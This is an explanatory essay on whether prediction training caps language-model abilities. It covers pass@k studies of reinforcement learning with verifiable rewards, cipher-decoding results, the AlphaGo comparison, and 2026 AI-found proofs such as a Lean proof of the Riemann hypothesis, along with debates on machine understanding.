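A theorem that Cao and Vempala published in December 2025 describes what a model could do if training found the weights with the lowest possible loss. The theorem uses tests, which are programs that take the text so far and the next k tokens, and output 0 or 1. A test might check whether a sum is right or a bracket is closed. Its "advantage" is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens than for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text.

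The theorem applies to any number of tokens k, any limit on the size and running time of the tests, and any small tolerance ε. It guarantees that minimizing the log loss will produce a network for which no test within those limits has an advantage greater than ε. The network's size has to grow roughly in proportion to k²(s + k)/ε⁴, where s is the size limit for the tests, but it doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

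The proof uses boosting, a way of turning any successful test into a better model:

1. Suppose a test flags 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones. Its advantage, a, is 0.2.
2. Multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e⁻ᵃ (here e is the number 2.718…), which is about 0.82, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model now produces flagged continuations 26% of the time.
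3. This lowers the log loss by at least a²/4k per token, using natural logarithms. For k = 10, that is 0.001.
4. A slightly larger network can do all this by itself, because it needs only the old network, the test and some bookkeeping.
5. So if a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists.

Nobody has to find the test or even know what it checks. To see whether a network is good enough, an engineer trains a slightly larger one and compares their losses. The loss can't keep falling by a fixed amount, so the larger network can do much better at only a limited number of sizes. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a list about ten times as long as that number, which gives at least a 90% chance that the first two networks are enough.

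This differs from LeCun's formula. If a small program can check a derivation of up to k tokens, faulty derivations will be hardly more common in the output of a network with the lowest loss for its size than in the training text. But this guarantee covers only the first k tokens the model writes after a piece of real text, so covering a much longer output requires a larger k.

The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward, but nearly all current language models are transformers. The network may also be extremely slow, because it may have to run through every possible continuation of k tokens. For some texts, this slowness seems unavoidable. A small program can check a list of a number's prime factors, so a model that passes the program's test has to factor the number, which is hard if multiplication is a one-way function.

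The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest loss, and the star puzzle shows that it may not. With two arms, the trained network has a loss of 1 bit because it guesses the first step, while a network that traced the path backward would have no loss. The right solution therefore has a lower log loss, but gradient descent fails to find it. A simple check of whether the path ends at the goal shows that the trained network is wrong half the time.

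Even the lowest possible prediction loss guarantees only that a model's output resembles its training text, mistakes included. If many derivations in that text are faulty, a model that writes only correct ones fails a test of resemblance that compares error rates.

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

Training can also produce a solution that works well on common text and poorly on rare text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse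 a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places appears on the internet over 100 times as often as one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

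A good predictor that can't decode reliably would make this kind of mistake. Suppose its decoding favors the right word over a more common word by 10 to 1, but the common word appears 50 times as often in text. When the predictor combines the two, it prefers the wrong word by 5 to 1. Taking word frequency into account like this is the best policy for reading a smudged letter. In a cipher, though, the letters determine the answer, so a model that decoded them reliably wouldn't need the frequencies. Log loss rewards learning to decode reliably, but only on the rare pages that contain such ciphers.

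These results are now out of date. McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), using an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% on making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on making them from the second letters, though the latter took far more tokens. The gap returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

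McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting a model run code might overcome the problem. A short program that shifts letters by 12 places works equally well whether or not the result is a likely sentence.

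## Whether further training goes beyond what prediction taught

OpenAI's o1 could decode rare ciphers that GPT-4 could not, but OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. Today's strongest systems all combine the two, so their successes, including the mathematical proofs of 2026, don't by themselves show what prediction can do. Those successes are consistent with the view that reinforcement learning took the models past a limit of prediction, and also with the view that it only brought out abilities the base models already had. Researchers compare models before and after reinforcement learning to find out which view is right.

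### Learning from answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often mark a model's work by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code on test cases. Researchers call training on such marks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A common method, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a problem and sample a group of answers, often 8 or 16, each with its own chain of thought.
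2. Give each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Adjust the weights to make every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

Suppose two answers out of eight are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so the method gives more weight to rare successes. But if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although it may be the kind it most needs to learn.

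During this training, the model learns only from answers it has written itself, so some researchers suspect that the training just selects among things the model could already do.

### How base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this suspicion by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts.

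They compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions in mathematics, and made similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they had started from caught up and usually overtook them. One run, starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, shows the change during training:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
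|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model can get much better on one attempt and slightly worse on 256 if training raises its chance of solving some problems and lowers its chance of solving others. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 6%. With 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both, and its pass@256 is 99.7%. Training then raises the first probability to 60% and lowers the second to 0.02%. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but the model now has only a 5% chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts, so pass@256 falls to about 52%.

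Yue and colleagues also found that the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. They concluded that the training helps a model find correct reasoning more efficiently but doesn't take its reasoning beyond the base model's. Distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger model, did raise the share of problems solved, however many attempts the model was given.

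This conclusion is awkward for both sides. If it is right, the abilities that reinforcement learning brings out came from training on prediction, but any limit on the base model would also limit the finished system.

### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the answers themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, five of the six clear cases had at least one sound chain of thought. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

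Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought were right, and used a small DeepSeek model to judge each chain several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version as usual when only the answers counted, but when the reasoning also had to be right, the trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

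They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. Then 82% of the rewarded answers come from sound chains, so training reinforces sound reasoning more often than flawed reasoning. The other 18% come from flawed chains, and in the team's own run, many right answers to easy problems still had faulty reasoning after 180 training steps.

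The AIME result is good evidence that the training does more than improve the odds of a lucky guess. But it relies on just 30 problems a year and on an AI judge that makes mistakes and might be biased toward the trained model's tidier style.

Limits on answer length can distort the comparison in the other direction. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that base models often ramble, so a limit cuts off more of their answers, which then count as wrong. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of one base model's answers, compared with 12% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. The base model never overtook DeepScaleR in 64 attempts under that limit, but clearly did when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

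Yang also checked whether such crossings could be chance. Among nine published models tested at the usual limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one crossing passed the test, and it passed narrowly. Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems, allowing them long answers. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model after between 11 and 63 attempts, and trailed it by about two percentage points at 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion weights didn't clearly fall behind.

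The effect that Yue and colleagues reported is therefore real in some models, but it is small. Yang found that training improved performance on hard problems on average. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

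### Longer training and harder tasks

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied to the skeptics in *ProRL* (2025). They suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one field, such as mathematics. They argued that longer training lets a model solve problems that its base model fails even with a great many attempts. One of the 1.5-billion-weight models in Yang's test was theirs. It gained 11.4 points with one attempt per problem but lost 2.1 with 128, so longer training didn't prevent the loss in competition mathematics, the only kind of task in Yang's main test.

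Longer training seems to change what a model learns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared inner features before and after training and found that a short run mainly teaches a model to lay out its answers properly. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while modest gains in reasoning built up more slowly.

The difficulty of the task matters more. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it on several kinds of task. In mathematics, they mostly found the familiar rise in pass@1 and fall in pass@1024. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, both measures rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. When a base model can already solve nearly every problem in a set given enough attempts, training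 has little room to raise pass@1024 and may lower it.

However, a rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model has learned a new method. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts goes from 10% to 64%, even if the model uses the same method. Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods directly and found that in 12.7% of the trained model's answers, the method didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, so many of these methods may not have been new.

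Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) tracked both measures while training a trillion-weight base model without human-written solutions. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". On this evidence, two teams could train the same model in the same way and reach opposite conclusions if one measured early and the other late.

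### Building a method out of steps

Whether training selects existing abilities or creates new ones depends partly on whether one counts single steps or whole solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem 35% of the time. The training has only selected steps the model could already take, but the model can now find a solution that the base model would almost never have produced.

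Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, saw something similar in a small network trained on artificial letter-rewriting rules. They first trained it from scratch to predict chains of single rewrites, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Then they gave it long strings to reduce to one letter and rewarded it only if the final letter was right. They limited it to 256 tokens, too few to finish the harder strings one rewrite at a time.

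The pretrained network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some with 16 attempts. It had begun to combine rewrites, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new strings. None of the shortcuts had been a single step in its pretraining. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check whether the shortcuts were valid, and most were.

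They also tried training the network to imitate only its own successful answers. It improved faster at first, then stalled. A successful answer can include an invalid rewrite that happened to do no harm, and the network learns to copy that too. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so it discourages rewrites that appear more often in the failures.

The results were similar for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After a first stage that taught it only single steps, it rarely solved problems too long for the token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. It also correctly used a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required.

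This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill. Its main weakness is that the researchers created the barrier themselves by limiting the length of answers. If allowed longer answers, the original networks might have solved many of the same problems by the slow method. The new skill was a shorter way of doing something they could already partly do.

Experiments on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine separate skills have had mixed results. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who taught models functions f and g separately and withheld every example of f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine the two. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models that had already seen two-part combinations handle three to five parts, but brought no improvement if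 they hadn't seen such examples. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on separate skills didn't reliably help with tasks that needed both. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero, before and after training, on most problems that require a new strategy.

Differences in pretraining may explain much of this. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan's team started from a large language model, whose pretraining text may already have included many examples of combining skills. Their own network learned far fewer shortcuts when the reducing steps in its pretraining text were scattered rather than consecutive, even though the share of such steps was the same.

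The wider conflict over pass@k also comes mainly from the choice of problems. Yue and colleagues used problems that base models could mostly solve given hundreds of attempts, which left little to discover. The studies that found large gains used tasks on which the base model nearly always failed but could manage some of the steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that pass@128 rose only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard but not out of reach. The scoring method and the length limit can easily reverse a two-point gap, but they can't explain a rise from no successes in 1,024 attempts to regular success within 16.

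Further training sometimes succeeds even from a very low starting point. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models on families of programming problems that their base models never solved, however many attempts they had. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy climbed abruptly to almost 100%. Since a group of answers with equal rewards provides no training signal, some attempts must have earned more than others before the climb.

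### Go with and without human games

People who expect reinforcement learning to go far beyond human text often cite the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

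AlphaGo had shown that a program can begin by imitating people and still surpass them, and AlphaGo Zero showed that the human games weren't necessary. Those games may have limited AlphaGo, but the two programs also differed in design, so the match between them doesn't show this. Silver and Sutton hope that systems learning from experience will repeat this success in other fields.

Like a Go program, a language model seems able to get beyond what it learned by imitation, at least where a program can check the answers. Starting from nothing is harder in language than in Go. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board, while a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step. Every game of Go also has a winner, so even two players making random moves produce a useful signal, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. A network that writes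 random tokens will practically never produce a correct proof, so all its rewards will be zero.

This is why reinforcement learning for language starts from a base model. Yue and colleagues call this starting point a "double-edged sword". The base model produces right answers often enough to learn from, but nearly everything it produces resembles its training text. Most outputs that don't are nonsense, and reinforcement learning discourages them.

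The biggest difference is that the rules of Go define winning completely, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for wise advice or a fair account of the causes of a war. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training on checkable answers as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Wen and colleagues note that even in these tasks, a right answer is a less complete measure of success than a win in Go, because any legal move that helps to win is a good move, while a right answer can follow from bad reasoning.

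Skills learned with a clear score may still help elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on checkable answers with training on open-ended prompts, where a second network trained to predict human preferences gave the rewards. Training on checkable answers improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far below those from the preference rewards, which also brought large gains in reasoning and programming. So developers can train models without a clear score, but the training then depends on what people prefer, which Silver and Sutton consider another limit.

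### The base model as a starting point

To be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning, a base model only needs to succeed at a task occasionally, or at least manage some of the steps. A ceiling at human level would therefore not prevent further training from going higher. The ceiling would be much more serious if it kept the success rate at practically zero.

Better base models lead to better results. In Tang and colleagues' work, the trillion-weight model reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a model a tenth of its size reached 71.7% after 5,200. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of many sizes on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss on the human games was a good predictor of its puzzle performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Training on prediction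 seems to affect how much later training can improve a model, and how quickly, even when the later training has a different objective.

A base model that never solves a problem may need only a little outside help. Cai and colleagues measured the limit of what a model could do by pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Before using reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems. Ten had taken the model more than 32 attempts to solve, and it hadn't solved the other ten in 256. Over three such rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while with ordinary reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions supplied something new, and the model learned them by predicting the next token.

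Tang and colleagues used next-token prediction in a similar way, without an outside teacher. After the first round of reinforcement learning, they collected the model's shortest correct solutions, cut out the redundant parts, and trained the original base model to predict them. The resulting model scored 92.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the model that had written the solutions scored 89.1%. The solutions came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, but the base model could learn from them through prediction alone. In this case, the original base model was limited by its training text, not by the objective of predicting it.

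The division between the two kinds of training is also partly habit. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tried reinforcement learning at earlier stages of pretraining and found it feasible and in several respects better than waiting until the end. Developers can alternate between finding better answers and training models to predict them, so a ceiling on one base model need not apply to the next. But each round requires a way to tell which answers are better. Where a program can check the answers, a base model's ceiling matters little as long as the model sometimes succeeds. In fields without such a check, it is much harder to get past the limits of human text and judgment.

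## What AI proofs in mathematics show about both questions

Mathematicians can check their results more strictly than researchers in any other field. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from the axioms by fixed rules, and a program then accepts or rejects it. Hales (2026) calls this kind of proof a formal proof in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, and lists the four-color theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have one. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems, often with formal proofs.

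### From an Erdős conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

In May an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it was given, and proved special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt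 to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime. About 78,627 of the numbers up to a million would then be prime, and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis implies that the difference for numbers up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Riemann's own version was that the important zeros of a function called zeta all lie on one "critical line".

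On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge published no readable paper with it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day. A written version would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier said it would fill over 250,000, but later admitted that he was joking.

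### Who had the idea, and how the companies trained the models

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which gives some idea of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for number-like systems called function fields. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, relies on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if every point on a list is a root ten times over, the list has at most ten points. The number of times a root repeats is called its multiplicity. A counterpart for whole numbers is hard to find because it would require something like differentiating them.

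Alpöge steered the work toward combining two ideas from a simplified setting. That led to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude then suggested that to count the primes up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

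The proof also built on other AI results. Alpöge's timeline starts with a theorem OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis when asked to, though it found a new result about zeta while trying. By the time of the proof, AI had also shown that no important zero lies more than 3/8 from the critical line.

The companies have disclosed much less about training. Both train their language models on prediction and then train them further, and nothing suggests these models are exceptions. But outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning the models had, whether Lean supplied the rewards, or how many machine-written proofs the training data contained. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the October results, with short summaries of the model's attempts. The proofs therefore can't settle the pass@k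 dispute.

### The ceiling at human level

No human text contained these proofs, so systems that start from prediction training can go beyond what people have already worked out, at least in mathematics. Much of the best human mathematics recombines known techniques, so a skeptic who describes the Riemann proof that way has not distinguished it from human work.

The AI proofs don't refute the positions of several well-known critics, which already allowed for such results. Sutton treated mathematics as a special case, LeCun accepted that a system can check proofs, and Cotton-Barratt expected progress to slow near human level only for base models.

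Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the event to Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, so a program that only imitated human players would almost never have played it. A good imitator of number theorists would presumably be just as unlikely to suggest a chain of √X theta lifts. If so, plain imitation didn't produce the idea. It could have come from further training, from a long search in the chain of thought, or from Alpöge's prompts, which set up the problem so well that Alpöge asked of Claude's answer, "what else could it be?"

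The length of the proof is relevant to LeCun's argument that errors build up. If each line takes about ten tokens, the code has 174 million tokens. A model would need an error rate of about one in 250 million per token to have an even chance of writing that much without a mistake, and Claude is very unlikely to be that accurate. But Lean reports where a proof fails, so a model can repair the faulty step and continue.

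### Counterexamples and easy targets

One could play down the results by saying that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A program can refute a claim about all shapes of some kind by finding just one for which it is false, and computers are good at searching. Proving the claim requires an argument that covers every case.

The figures don't support this. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. It also found that 32 of the top 100 problems had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

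The worry that the solved problems happened to suit AI is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, and nobody had said in advance which ones it would solve. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because people had picked it out beforehand. According to Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, people had named it more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution in about 2035.

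### Whether the success carries over to other fields

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, responded to the October release within a day. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the system's architecture, training or failure rate, so outsiders had "zero idea" how far the result generalizes. The system might be a step toward general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works only where a program can check the answers.

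Leech and colleagues' figures now give a rough failure rate. The model also doesn't seem to need Lean to find a proof, since more than half of the October results came without a complete Lean version. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its account of an earlier batch from August, that its model found the arguments first and put them into Lean afterward. But Lean could still have played a large part in training, and Marcus is right that nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

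The best evidence against the "no generality" view comes from tests in other fields. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, reported that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on checkable ones. This makes it unlikely that recent progress is confined to fields with automatic checks, but it doesn't show that models do equally well in both. METR's most impressive figure, that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, is for tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, which is fairly close to mathematics. And developers train their models on many kinds of task at once, so better results on hard-to-score work don't show that skill in proving theorems carried over.

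A program can check a mathematical proof but not an explanation, so mathematics allows a comparison between work that can be checked automatically and work that can't. Najib Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses language models a lot in research, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that their explanations are much less impressive than their other work. The models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. Idrissi has also seen little evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results should organize a paper. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, calls AI's record on explanation "decidedly mixed", according to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*.

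If the same kind of system is much better at proving theorems than at explaining them, automatic checking probably accounts for part of the difference. But Idrissi's view is one user's impression and predates the Riemann proof. A fairer test would give mathematicians unlabeled human and AI explanations of the same proof, then set them problems that only someone who had followed the argument could solve.

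Yudkowsky also limits his claim to work that can be checked. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Marcus might accept that and still doubt that the methods will work for advice or history. Yudkowsky is alarmed because developers can also test whether they have built better AI, so success there could indirectly lead to progress in other fields.

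### Applying the four definitions to the Riemann proof

Whether "it" understands the Riemann proof depends on what "it" refers to. Alpöge, Claude and Lean produced the proof together. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the three form a distributed system, and Claude alone is a trained system. The Clay Mathematics Institute faces a practical version of this problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the rules of its $1 million prize come from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether to pay (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

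On the ability account, understanding a subject requires doing several things with it reliably, and a proof is only one right answer to one very hard question. There is some evidence that AI systems can do more. McBurnett describes how Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, 1/58 of its previous length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation. The company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number fields, so far assuming that three published theorems are correct. But people directed this work, and it involved several different systems.

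A what-if question would be a better test. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that closely resembles zeta but has zeros off the critical line, so any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail at some step when applied to their function. A model that understands the proof should be able to say which step fails and why. It should also be able to do this repeatedly, without hints, for functions nobody has written about.

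The internal-model account requires evidence from inside Claude, which only Anthropic can collect because no one else has the unreleased model's weights. Researchers could start with a fact that the proof depends on, such as what a theta lift does to a certain function, and look for a state inside Claude that represents it. If they changed that state, Claude's attempts at the proof should go wrong in the way the altered fact implies. The Lean code can't replace this experiment because it doesn't record how Claude produced it.

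Even if understanding involves compression, as Wilkenfeld proposes, the proof's length of 17.4 million lines seems to be weak evidence against Claude's understanding, because it shows little about how Claude represents the argument. Alpöge has said that he made the proof long on purpose and that most of it is probably unnecessary, and a much shorter version appeared within days.

Grounding is less of a problem here than in most fields. People can't see the number 7 the way they can see a dog, and 7 is prime because of its relations to other numbers. Text describes those relations fully, so Piantadosi and Hill's view that concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts works about as well for "prime" as for any word. Harnad might still want a link between number words and counting, which someone could test for by having Claude count objects through a camera. Bender and Koller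 could reply that Lean code is only more form and that Claude still has no intention to communicate anything. Another proof wouldn't answer them, because the dispute is over what meaning requires. Even if Claude understands "prime", that is weak evidence that it understands "coconut", which text describes much less completely.

If understanding requires consciousness, the proof is no evidence either way about whether Claude understands. Searle could grant that his Chinese Room could print the same 17.4 million lines and still deny that it understood them. Alpöge writes that Claude "danced, and sparkled" near the end, but this describes how the work looked to Alpöge and doesn't show whether Claude experienced anything.

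### The parrot description after the proof

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson meant the title of his post about "stochastic parrots" sarcastically, though many people on social media took the title seriously. His underlying argument is that a program that only stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning, couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, so "stochastic parrots" must be the wrong description.

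Producing text until Lean accepts some of it isn't enough to explain the parrot's success, because Lean rejects only invalid steps, and most valid steps lead nowhere. Suppose a proof has 100 turning points, each with ten valid ways to continue, only one of which leads to the goal. A program that chose at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Some part of the system other than Lean must therefore be good at picking out promising steps.

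The best reply from defenders of the parrot description is that it was mainly about meaning and intent. As Margaret Mitchell insists, it applies to a language model, not to the larger system around it, which here included a proof checker and a professional mathematician who chose the direction. If so, a language model could help prove any number of theorems without meaning anything by them. This position is consistent, and no proof could refute it. But its defenders have to drop the word "haphazardly" from the original description, and they can't use the description to predict what language models will fail to do.

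### Whether people understand the proof

People so far understand very little of the proof, whatever Claude understands. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for promoting Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's remark about theta lifts points to the central idea, but other mathematicians can't learn from it which of the proof's millions of lines matter or why the idea works.

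The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this undermines the achievement itself. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Readers could also, in principle, check the proof themselves, so they didn't have to trust someone else to believe the theorem. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean verified 17.4 million lines has to trust the software.

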